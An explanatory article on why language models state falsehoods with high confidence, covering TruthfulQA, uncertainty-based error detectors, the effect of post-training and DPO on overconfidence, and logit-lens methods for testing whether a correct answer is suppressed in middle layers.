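# Confident misconceptions in language models, and whether the correct answer can be read from their middle layers

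## What a confident misconception is, and three explanations of it

Language models sometimes state a falsehood with near-certainty and repeat it each time a user asks. Such an error is a confident misconception when it reflects a common false belief or a wrong association the model picked up in training. For example, when a user asks Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for the capital of Saskatchewan, it answers Saskatoon with a probability of 0.987. The capital is Regina; Saskatoon is the province's largest city. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report this case in *The Alignment Paradox*. They put 22,267 factual questions to five families of models and counted an error as confident when the model gave it a probability of 0.95 or more.

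Many safeguards against false answers check for low probability. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.35, the software around it can withhold the answer or send the question to a person. Saskatoon, at 0.987, passes such a filter. Researchers have therefore turned to the inside of the model, where the answer forms over dozens of successive layers. Regina may have been the leading answer at a middle layer before a later layer displaced it, in which case it might be possible to recover it. This idea combines several claims, some with much better evidence than others.

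### Kinds of false answer

A model that lacks the relevant information may produce a plausible answer, such as a founding year for an obscure university. It may repeat a popular myth from its training text. It may confuse one entity with a related one, as with Saskatoon. Or it may pick up the falsehood from the prompt, because the user suggested it or because the examples in the prompt were wrong.

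Most errors in the best-documented collection are confusions between entities. Huang and colleagues classified a sample of 500 confident errors. In 44.2% the model had named a close neighbour within the same narrow topic, in 31.8% a more famous or typical instance (such as Saskatoon for the capital of Saskatchewan), and in 14.6% a contemporary of the right person. The remaining 9.4% were plausible strings where the model seemed to have no knowledge at all. These shares partly reflect the questions, which came from two trivia-style datasets that mostly ask for names. It is also hard to tell a guess from a confusion by the model's output alone, because a model that had never learned the capital of Saskatchewan might well guess the province's best-known city.

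Other errors start in the prompt, and the model may answer correctly without the misleading text. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites earlier work in which false worked examples overrode a correct internal answer at a particular layer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors of this kind. They picked questions that a model consistently answered correctly, added a mildly distracting preamble to them (for instance, a child asking for help with a school project), and collected the confident errors that followed. This selection excludes any question on which the model is certain of a wrong answer from the start, as might be the case if Qwen3-8B answered Saskatoon every time. They left those errors to future work.

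### TruthfulQA and the effect of size

The standard test for popular myths is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote all the questions themselves. They started with questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training), and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write another 380, which they did not test on the model first. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts.

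TruthfulQA tests for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely given the text a model trained on. A wrong product for 1,241 × 123 does not qualify, because nothing in the text favours that particular number, and a better-trained model should make fewer such mistakes. But a model that predicts human writing better is more likely to repeat myths. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The 350-million-parameter version said only that you smash a mirror, which is true but useless.

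The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. The largest model in a family generally did worse than the smaller ones. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J, an open imitation of GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than a version sixty times smaller. To check whether odd phrasing caused this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in their questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, and on those the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores. This is decent evidence that the myths themselves caused most of the errors, although GPT-3's scores are low partly because the first batch of questions consisted of ones it had failed.

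The size effect has mostly disappeared. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, introduced a version in which a model chooses between one true and one false answer. The post rates Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, as probably close to human level, and reports that scores now seem to rise with scale even in models not trained as assistants. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) found both the old trend and the new one in a dataset of 63 such models. In most families, truthfulness fell as general ability rose among the small models, then rose with it among the larger ones. The turning point ranged from 0.12 to 7 billion parameters. Some of these turning points rest on as few as three models. The account is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 result, in which GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters still did worse than its smaller versions,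 so training data may matter more than size.

A near-human score on this test also means less than it seems to. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, agree that current models approach the human baseline on the two-choice version. But they trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and negation. Without access to the question, it labels 68.9% of the answers correctly, largely because true answers to questions about myths tend to contain a "no". The older multiple-choice format was even weaker, since a decision tree could reach 79.6% on it with the question hidden, according to *Gaming TruthfulQA*.

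Models may have performed differently on myths outside the benchmark. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared models and people on 28 statements about autism. The models were wrong on 44.8% and the people on 36.2%. GPT-4, the best model, was wrong on 41.6%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the models of 2026, and an error rate alone does not measure how confident the wrong answers were.

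### The parts of a model that matter here

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. It converts each token of the question into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through 36 layers. Each layer computes an update for the vector at each position and adds it to that vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream.

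After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position (normalisation) and multiplies it by the output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get a probability, so the difference between two tokens' scores determines the ratio of their probabilities. In the Saskatchewan case, the leading first token scored 4.35 points higher than the runner-up, so it was about 77 times as probable. The model emits a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The figure of 0.987 is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

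The middle layers can be read because every layer adds to the same sum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers can split a token's final score into the contributions of individual layers to see which ones raised it. They can also apply the normalisation and the output matrix at layer 16 to rank the whole vocabulary there, which is the idea behind the logit lens. The gold answer is the one a dataset records as correct, and the gold rank is the position of its first token in this ranking, with 1 the best. Most studies track the first token, though it is a crude stand-in for the whole answer ("Saskatoon" shares its first six letters with "Saskatchewan", which is already in the question). *PatchLens* (2026) warns that all such readings show information present in a layer's vector, which may not be what the model uses or ends up saying.

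Training has two stages. The first uses a very large body of text to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The second, post-training, uses example answers and human preferences to turn the base model into an assistant. The Qwen3-8B model that answered "Saskatoon" had been post-trained. In all five model families that Huang and colleagues tested, the post-trained version made at least ten times as many confident errors as its base model.

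### Why Saskatoon?

The simplest explanation is that the model never learned the fact. Its training text may have mentioned Regina's status too rarely, or the model may not have retained it. The model then relies on a general expectation that a capital is a well-known city, and on the knowledge that Saskatoon is a well-known city in Saskatchewan. On this view, the high probability reflects how post-training sharpens answers, and the model holds no correct answer to retrieve. Regina may still rise in the ranking as the layers narrow the answer to Canadian cities, but it should rise no further than Moose Jaw or Prince Albert. Researchers therefore need to compare it with a matched false answer, a wrong answer of the same type, before they can draw conclusions from a good gold rank.

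Alternatively, the model did learn that Regina is the capital, but its association with Saskatoon is stronger. Both cities become more probable in later layers, with Saskatoon always ahead. Imitative falsehoods could easily work like this, since the web contains both the myth and its correction, and the myth may be more common.

The last explanation is the one that gives hope of a rescue. Here some middle layer favours Regina, and later layers add vectors that lower its score or raise Saskatoon's past it. Only in this case is the correct answer suppressed. The three accounts predict different paths through the layers:

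| Explanation | Gold rank across the layers | Against the model's wrong answer | Against matched false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Poor, or improving only with the topic | Behind once the wrong answer emerges | No better |
| Beaten throughout | Good, often still near the top at the end | Behind at every layer where either stands out | Better |
| Suppressed late | Best in the middle, worse near the output | Ahead in the middle, then overtaken | Better in the middle |

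In the Saskatchewan case, Regina's first token ranked 2nd at layer 16 and 14th one layer before the end. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a late reversal, and it does look like one. But Regina was not the top token at layer 16, and confirming a reversal would require the ranks of Saskatoon and another Saskatchewan city at the same layers. A rank of 14 out of 151,936 is also still very high. A token's rank can fall without any layer suppressing it if a dozen other tokens gain more, so a low rank at the output doesn't prove suppression.

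A bad rank doesn't prove that the model lacks the answer, either. *PatchLens* notes that information on which later layers rely may never appear as a top-ranked token. At layer 16, the model could store Regina in a form that the output matrix does not pick up. The first explanation is therefore the hardest to establish, because it claims that something is absent and the method can miss what is present. Different errors may also have different explanations. Huang and colleagues see late reversals mainly on well-known facts and missing knowledge mainly on obscure ones.

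### Registering an error, containing the answer, recovering it

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating three different findings as one.

A model registers an error if its internal vectors differ in some systematic way between its right and its wrong answers. Huang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take a layer's vector as input, on 2,000 confident correct answers and 2,000 confident errors. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.82. AUROC is the probability that a probe rates a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5. Such a probe might flag Saskatoon as doubtful, but it cannot name Regina as the correct answer. It may have learned only to detect that a topic is unfamiliar to the model, which would also be true if the model had never learned the fact. Because the probes only separate right answers from wrong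 ones, they cannot show whether the vectors retain the correct answer, though Huang and colleagues at one point cite them as evidence that the vectors do not.

The claim that the model contains the answer is stronger. It requires something inside the model that singles out Regina from other plausible cities, such as a gold rank consistently better than the ranks of matched false answers. To check this, researchers must already know that Regina is correct, because otherwise they wouldn't know which token to follow.

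The correct answer is recoverable only if a procedure can pick it out without being told what it is. Someone who reads layer 16 without knowing the capital sees a ranked list of tokens, with Regina second and nothing to mark it as correct. "Take the second token at layer 16" would be a recovery procedure, and it would be useful if it corrected wrong answers across many questions without changing answers that were already right. A model can contain a correct answer that nobody can recover in this sense, but that doesn't directly help a user who wants to know the capital of Saskatchewan.

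Most of the studies that look inside models use questions about entities. Huang and colleagues used PopQA, whose questions come from entries in the database Wikidata, and TriviaQA. Simhi and colleagues used TriviaQA and a similar set. Entity questions are practical because an answer such as "Regina" has a first token whose rank researchers can follow. The question of what happens when you smash a mirror has many correct answers, such as "You get broken glass" or "Nothing much", and they start with different words. Few studies have looked inside models as they answer questions about popular myths, and a pattern that holds when models confuse one city with another may not hold for a belief that millions of people have written down.

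## What a model's output reveals about a confident error

Someone who asks Qwen3-8B for the capital of Saskatchewan sees only the word "Saskatoon". The software that runs the model can also read the probability of every token and run the same question many times. Most error detectors use this information to estimate the model's uncertainty, assuming that wrong answers come with more uncertainty than right ones. That is true of many errors, but much less so of confident ones.

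### Probability and entropy

The simplest detector flags any answer whose probability falls below a threshold. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, rather than their product, keeps an answer from scoring lower just because it is longer. Some studies use only the first token's probability because, as Simhi and colleagues observed, the later tokens of a name often have a high probability whether or not the name is correct.

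The geometric mean is a poor measure of confidence for wordy answers. One version of the open-weight model Mistral-7B replies in full sentences, and Huang and colleagues counted only 13 errors from it at 0.95 or above, compared with 186 from its base model. Filler words such as "official" have many alternatives, so their probabilities are lower and they bring down the average. At a threshold of 0.80, the wordier version had more errors than the base model, 1,473 compared with 1,341. Whether an error counts as confident can therefore depend on how wordy the model is.

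Token entropy is calculated from the probabilities of all candidates for the next token. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each token, and the result is in nats. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 11.9 nats for Qwen3-8B when all 151,936 tokens are equally likely. If Saskatoon's first token and the runner-up shared all the probability, at 0.987 and 0.013, the entropy would be about 0.07 nats. When one token has a very high probability, entropy is low almost by definition, so the two measures are not independent checks.

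Even among answers given with confidence above 0.95, a model's output can help distinguish errors from correct answers. Huang and colleagues took 500 confident errors and 500 confident correct answers from each of two post-trained models. The entropy of the output separated them with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B, slightly better than the probability of the answer. This is too weak for a practical filter, since one that caught 95% of the errors would also flag 85% of Mistral's correct answers and 76% of Qwen's. When Huang and colleagues discarded the least certain fifth of all answers above 0.95, accuracy rose only from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

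### Agreement among samples

Another approach is to ask the question ten times and see whether the answers agree. For this, the model has to choose its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The software divides every score by it before computing the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.7, a common choice, Saskatoon's lead of 4.35 points becomes 6.2 points, and the odds against the runner-up go from 77 to 1 to about 500 to 1. If we ignore all other tokens, ten samples would then start with the same token about 98% of the time, so their agreement would add little to what we already know from the probability.

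Simple counting also treats "Saskatoon" and "It's the city of Saskatoon" as different answers. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, fixes this in three steps. The software samples several answers. A second, smaller model then checks each pair of answers, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the software computes the entropy over the groups instead of the tokens. Suppose that seven of ten answers mean Saskatoon, two mean Regina and one means Moose Jaw. If each group's probability is its share of the samples, the semantic entropy is

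−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.80 nats.

The formula contains the sizes of the groups and nothing about which group is right:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 7 Saskatoon, 2 Regina, 1 Moose Jaw | 0.80 |
| 7 Regina, 2 Saskatoon, 1 Moose Jaw | 0.80 |
| 10 Saskatoon | 0 |
| 10 Regina | 0 |

Papers also compute it differently. The formula that Simhi and colleagues print gives every group equal weight, which would yield 1.42 for the 7/2/1 split, so values from different studies may not be comparable.

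Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, which they defined as errors where fifteen samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's default answer. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a science dataset. Semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models, but on self-consistent errors its AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.54. A value below 0.5 means that errors tended to have lower entropy than correct answers. This is largely because the errors were selected for having fifteen matching samples, whereas some of the correct answers presumably varied.

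Tan and colleagues counted errors in Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Comparing answers with a second model may catch more of these errors than sampling the same model again. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Llama3.1-70B is much larger, though, so the overlap may be small simply because it answers more of the questions correctly.

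### Asking the model how sure it is

A detector can also ask the model whether its own answer is true and record the probability of the token "True", a method called P(True). Tan and colleagues found that P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, where it beat semantic entropy in seven of eight comparisons, and 0.67 to 0.85 on varying errors. P(True) seems to capture a little information that resampling misses, but not enough to rely on. Another method is to have the model state its confidence in words or as a percentage, but Simhi and colleagues cite earlier work that found such reports often unreliable.

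Current models show the same weakness when they check text for errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested six models as judges of whether a text contained false or unsupported material. Their confidence distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well. Several judges made 10–30% of their errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more, and the two GPT-6 models were more overconfident than the rest.

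### Errors on questions the model can answer

None of these detectors can show whether a model that answered wrongly had the right answer available. Simhi and colleagues tested whether the model could answer each question before they added their distracting preambles. They gave it three worked examples and then asked the question six times, once taking the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding) and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They kept the questions on which the model consistently gave the exact answer.

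Besides the child's request for help, they used a preamble with deliberate spelling mistakes about two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that Bob only needs to pass. One worked example with a correct answer followed each preamble. They counted a reply as an error if its first ten tokens did not contain the right answer, and used a set of rules to exclude synonyms and near-matches.

With the child's preamble, the base version of Mistral-7B still answered 18,916 TriviaQA questions correctly and got 691 (3.5%) wrong. About 20% of those errors, or roughly 140, had a first-token probability above 0.5. Simhi and colleagues chose 0.5 because it best separated Mistral's errors from its correct answers, but it is a much lower threshold than 0.95. The post-trained version was more confident, with about 20% of its errors above 0.9. Across the models and certainty measures in the study, between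 10% and 40% of errors exceeded the threshold set for that model and measure.

The high-certainty errors also recurred across preambles more often than other errors did. Of the TriviaQA questions on which the post-trained Mistral made a high-certainty error under either of two preambles, it made one under both on 36%. The equivalent figure was 8% for random selections of its errors and 14% for its least certain errors. In the base version the gap was small, at 28% for high-certainty errors and 23% for the least certain ones.

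Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. Simhi and colleagues print six examples, and at least two of the supposedly false answers are defensible. Asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, a Gemma model (from Google) answered "species richness", which is the standard term, but the dataset's answer is "biodiversity". Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, another Gemma model answered Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 series, while the dataset's answer is June Lockhart, from the original. The other examples include clear mistakes, such as naming J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book. Still, when a question has two good answers, a small change of prompt could easily switch a model from one to the other.

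Where the errors are real, a user could get the right answer by leaving out the preamble, since the model answers correctly without it. That doesn't help with Qwen3-8B's mistaken answer of Saskatoon, because that question had no preamble.

### Confidence before and after post-training

Huang and colleagues studied errors like the Saskatoon one in five pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Across all 22,267 questions, the base models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the post-trained versions each made between 560 and 2,061. The increase ranged from 10-fold for Mistral-Nemo-12B to 35-fold for Qwen3-8B, which went from 50 to 1,768. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false. The errors were most common for moderately obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

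Post-training also made the models more confident when they were right, so it helps to measure confident errors as a share of all answers given a probability above 0.95. For the base version of Mistral-7B, 97 of 2,475 such answers were wrong, or 4%, which is about the error rate that a probability of 0.95 implies. For the post-trained version, 1,366 of 5,499 were wrong, or 25%.

Resampling did not expose most of these errors. Huang and colleagues drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, and 68.4% of Mistral-7B's confident errors persisted, as did 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's. The correct answer appeared in only about 7% of Mistral's samples and about 6% of Qwen's. Raising the temperature to 1 cut Mistral's share of persistent errors to 44%, but the correct answer appeared in just 12% of samples. Most of the additional answers were also wrong.

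They also report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on post-trained ones. They don't make clear whether both figures cover all answers or only confident ones. Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked well on errors that vary in post-trained models, so a drop this large would be surprising across all answers, though it would fit their results if it were limited to confident errors.

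Part of the increase comes from the format of the conversation. Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat template, a fixed wrapper that marks who is speaking. Without the template, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. The corresponding base models had made 63, 92 and 18. Removing the template therefore eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for LLaMA. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the model's weights account for most of the overconfidence, but that doesn't seem to hold for Qwen or LLaMA. The weights clearly matter too, because the post-trained models still made four to fourteen times as many confident errors as their base models without the template. The comparison is imperfect, since the base models' prompt included two worked examples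 and the bare prompt for the post-trained models had none.

### Why preference training might widen the gap

Confident errors increased at each stage of post-training in Tülu 3, an openly documented series built on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The base model made 63. Training on example answers raised this to 258, training on preferences to 621, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers to 852. The top-ranked token's average lead over the runner-up also grew at every stage, from 1.26 to 2.02 points. Confident correct answers rose from 6.5% of all questions to 24.6%.

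Huang and colleagues blame the preference stage in particular, and offer a mathematical argument about its usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It compares the model with a frozen copy from the start of training. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, minus the same amount for the rejected one. The loss that training tries to reduce is

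−ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

and β is a constant, 0.1 in most of their experiments. The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ). Its size is 0.05 when Δ is 0, 0.027 when Δ is 10 and 0.0007 when Δ is 50. It shrinks but never reaches zero, so there is always some pressure to widen the gap.

According to the argument, when the model never learned a fact, the frozen copy gives both responses about the same low probability, so it does not limit the gap between them. Training can then reduce the loss by raising the score of the leading token, whether or not that token is correct. In the limit, the token's probability approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0.

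This explains why DPO has no natural stopping point, but the proof covers less than Huang and colleagues claim. A model can widen the gap between two responses by making the rejected one less likely, without becoming nearly certain of the preferred one. The proof also concerns pairs in the training data, and extending it to trivia questions that are almost entirely absent from that data requires a further assumption. It also doesn't explain the fourfold rise in Tülu's confident errors before any preference training.

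The experiments partly support the theory. Huang and colleagues trained the post-trained Mistral-7B further on 3,000 preference pairs. One pass over the data raised its confident errors only slightly, from 1,615 to 1,641, and with β set to 0.2 they fell to 1,595. The count rose to 2,409 after eight passes, then dropped to 2,137 after ten, even though the first token's lead kept growing.

They also tested a version of DPO that caps the gap, with a lower cap where the frozen copy is uncertain. After eight passes, the model trained this way made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than with standard DPO. This is decent evidence that the gap matters in prolonged training, but weaker evidence about the tenfold increases in released models, whose makers used other data and several kinds of training. The cap did not raise accuracy, which stayed close to its starting level at 47.6%, while standard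 DPO lowered it to 42.9% by the tenth pass.

### Conflicting figures in the same paper

The exact numbers in *The Alignment Paradox* are uncertain because its tables are inconsistent. On the same 22,267 questions, the post-trained Qwen3-8B makes 1,768 confident errors according to the main results, but 924 according to the breakdown by dataset (680 on PopQA and 244 on TriviaQA).

The accuracy figures are a bigger problem because they conflict. In the main results, every base model is more accurate than its post-trained version. Mistral-7B, for example, falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training. In the breakdown, which omits Mistral-Nemo-12B, every post-trained model is more accurate than its base version. Mistral-7B rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The paper doesn't explain this reversal, which changes how often confident answers appear to be wrong.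 For Qwen3-8B, 26% of answers with confidence above 0.95 are wrong in the main results, compared with 8% in the breakdown.

The Saskatchewan example has a smaller discrepancy. Huang and colleagues report a first-token entropy of 0.048 nats, but a lead of 4.35 points implies at least 0.068 nats.

The main finding holds despite all this. Confident errors increase at least tenfold for every pair in both tables, and Simhi and colleagues independently found that post-trained models were more certain of their errors. The size of the increase remains uncertain, as does whether post-training makes models less accurate overall.

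### Correct answers among the runners-up

A model's output also includes probabilities for answers it did not choose. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for correct answers among these. In their example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives Olympia a high probability. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the k highest-scoring tokens. For LLaMA3-8B on questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, they report a Hits@1 of 17.2% and a Hits@5 of 57.9%. Their detailed results are lower, with a Hits@5 of at most 48.3%. Hits@100 is around 90%.

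These figures probably overstate what the model knows. Tao and colleagues count a hit when a token shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "Region" counts as a hit for Regina. Among a hundred tokens, some will match by accident, and they do not report how often a comparable false answer would score a hit. Accidental matches may explain why LLaMA3-8B's Hits@100 barely drops between the most and least popular DBpedia subjects, from 90.5% to 87.1%, while its accuracy falls by almost half, from 9.8% to 5.1%. Tao and colleagues take this to mean that the model retains obscure facts it fails to express. That may be part of the explanation, but the loose matching rule makes it hard to tell.

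Even with a perfect matching rule, Hits@k would show only that the correct answer is among the candidates. It identifies that answer by checking the candidates against the known answer, which a user doesn't have.

Tao and colleagues tested one way of choosing a candidate without knowing the correct answer. Their prompt allowed the model to reply "unsure", and more than half of LLaMA3-8B's replies on DBpedia were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. They removed such tokens, took the most probable remaining candidate and let the model continue from there. On the most popular subjects, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6%, far below the 48.3% that might be possible, judging by Hits@5. The best result, for LLaMA3-70B, was a rise from 11.2% to 23.0%.

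This procedure works only because "unsure" is easy to recognise as a non-answer. But to pass over "Saskatoon" and take the next candidate, a user would first have to know that it was wrong.

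## How the correct answer is read from inside the model

The candidates at the output reflect the updates from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. To find out whether Regina ranked first earlier, researchers need to turn a middle layer's vector into a ranking of tokens. The simplest tool for this is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

### The logit lens

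Let h_ℓ be the vector at one position after layer ℓ, and F_k the update that layer k adds. Because every layer adds to the same running total, the vector after the last layer, L, is

h_L = h_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + F_(ℓ+2) + … + F_L

The model's output probabilities are softmax(W_U Norm(h_L)). Here Norm is the final normalisation, W_U is the output matrix, with one row for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens by setting all the later updates to zero:

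p_ℓ = softmax(W_U Norm(h_ℓ))

The lens leaves out no updates at the last layer, so it gives the model's actual output. At layer 16 of Qwen3-8B, it leaves out 20 updates.

The output matrix can plausibly read the middle layers, even though it only receives vectors from the last layer during training, because all the layers add to the same running total. A layer can raise Regina's score by adding a vector that points along Regina's row of the output matrix. That vector stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, so the output matrix can read it well before the last layer. In GPT-2, the lens's predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer, which suggests that much of the information was in a form the output matrix could read.

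Researchers usually apply the lens at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the first token of its answer. *PatchLens* explains that each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The answer that comes afterwards therefore can't affect the reading.

### Rank, log-probability and margin

The gold rank is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how far apart the tokens' scores are. A token in second place may be a tenth of a point behind the first or ten points behind.

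The gold log-probability, ln p_ℓ(gold), can show a stronger reading of the correct answer even when the rank stays the same, as *LoOPSD* (2026) notes. The paper tracked this measure through the layers of Qwen3-4B on ProofWriter, a logical reasoning dataset. The measure's weakness is that it depends on every other token. If a wrong first token has a probability of 0.95 at the output, the gold log-probability cannot exceed ln 0.05, about −3.0, whatever caused the error.

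The margin compares the gold answer directly with the answer the model stated. If z_ℓ is a token's score before the softmax, the margin is

m_ℓ = z_ℓ(gold) − z_ℓ(stated) = ln p_ℓ(gold) − ln p_ℓ(stated)

The two expressions are equal because the softmax divides both tokens' exponentiated scores by the same sum. Adding the same constant to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) uses differences between scores for this reason.

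For a confident error, the margin at the output is always negative. In the Saskatchewan case it is −4.35 or lower, because Saskatoon's first token led the runner-up by 4.35. If the suppression hypothesis is correct, the margin was positive at some earlier layer.

### Answers of several tokens

A lens reading at the end of the question covers only the first token of the answer, and many names have more than one. *PatchLens* reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. To score a whole answer that the model did not give, researchers use teacher forcing. They feed the model the question followed by that answer, and record the probability of each answer token given the text before it. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) explains that language models normally train the same way, predicting each token from the true preceding text rather than from their own earlier predictions.

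Suppose that a model splits Regina into "Reg" and "ina", and that these tokens get log-probabilities of −9.0 and −0.1, or probabilities of about 0.00012 and 0.90. The average log-probability is −4.55, or about 0.011 per token, which makes Regina look like a weak but realistic candidate even though the model had only about one chance in 8,100 of starting its answer with "Reg". The second token was likely only because the researchers had already supplied the first, and "ina" is an easy way to complete "Reg" in an answer about a Canadian city.

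The choice of score can change which answer comes out ahead. The following table uses invented numbers to compare Regina with Yorkton, another city in Saskatchewan, which this model treats as one token:

| Answer | Token log-probabilities | First token | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regina | −9.0, −0.1 | −9.0 | −9.1 | −4.55 |
| Yorkton | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |

The sum is the log-probability that the model would produce these tokens in this order. By that measure, the model is about 22 times as likely to answer Yorkton as Regina. Regina has the higher average because its second token is easy to predict.

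The sum avoids this but penalises long answers. The first-token score avoids both effects but can't distinguish answers that start with the same fragment. "Reg" could also start "Region" or "Reginald". It's best to report the score of every token and to compare the gold answer with wrong answers that have the same number of tokens.

Teacher forcing also affects readings from the middle layers. If researchers apply the lens at the position of "Reg", a middle layer may rank "ina" first. This doesn't show that the model encodes the capital of Saskatchewan, since the input already contains half of the answer. Only the reading at the position before "Reg" is independent of the supplied answer.

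### A worked example

This example uses two invented models to show how these measures work together. Both models have 36 layers, treat each city as a single token, and answer Saskatoon with near-certainty. Yorkton is the matched false answer. The city columns show scores before the softmax.

| Model and layer | Regina | Saskatoon | Yorkton | Regina minus Saskatoon | Regina minus Yorkton | Gold rank |
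|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, layer 12 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 4,000 |
| A, layer 24 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | +2.5 | +4.0 | 1 |
| A, layer 36 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 5.8 | −5.0 | +2.2 | 9 |
| B, layer 12 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 4,000 |
| B, layer 24 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 7.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | 3 |
| B, layer 36 | 6.0 | 13.0 | 6.1 | −7.0 | −0.1 | 14 |

Model A's readings support suppression. At layer 24, Regina is about 12 times as probable as Saskatoon and 55 times as probable as Yorkton. By the output, Saskatoon is about 148 times as probable as Regina. Regina's lead over Yorkton also shrank from 4.0 to 2.2 points, so the later layers lowered Regina relative to a city that was never a likely answer. If that lead had stayed at 4.0, the later layers would have raised Saskatoon without lowering Regina.

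In model B, the gold rank also improves, from 4,000 to 3 at layer 24, and then worsens to 14. At layer 24, Yorkton scores slightly higher than Regina, and Regina never overtakes Saskatoon at any layer. The model has narrowed the answer down to cities in Saskatchewan by layer 24, but nothing in the table suggests that it associates Regina with being the capital. The change in rank is therefore not enough to show that the model had identified the answer and then lost it. The ranks that Huang and colleagues reported for Regina could come from a model like either A or B.

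*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a real example of a score that rises and then falls. The study used a 28-layer model and prompts that forbade it to use a certain word. Under the logit lens, the word's probability was close to zero through layer 21 in all conditions. When the model went on to obey, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. When it went on to use the word anyway, the probability kept rising. Without the instruction, the probability rose almost identically for both groups of prompts. This comparison makes it likely that the instruction had something to do with the fall, which on its own could have many causes. The result is evidence that the lens can detect suppression, but a forbidden word is not a correct answer, so factual errors may not work the same way.

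### Choosing the matched false answers

Regina has to be compared with more than one matched false answer, because a model that did not know the capital would still rank it above a single false answer half of the time by chance. With nine false answers, Regina would rank first by chance about one time in ten, assuming all ten cities were equally familiar to the model.

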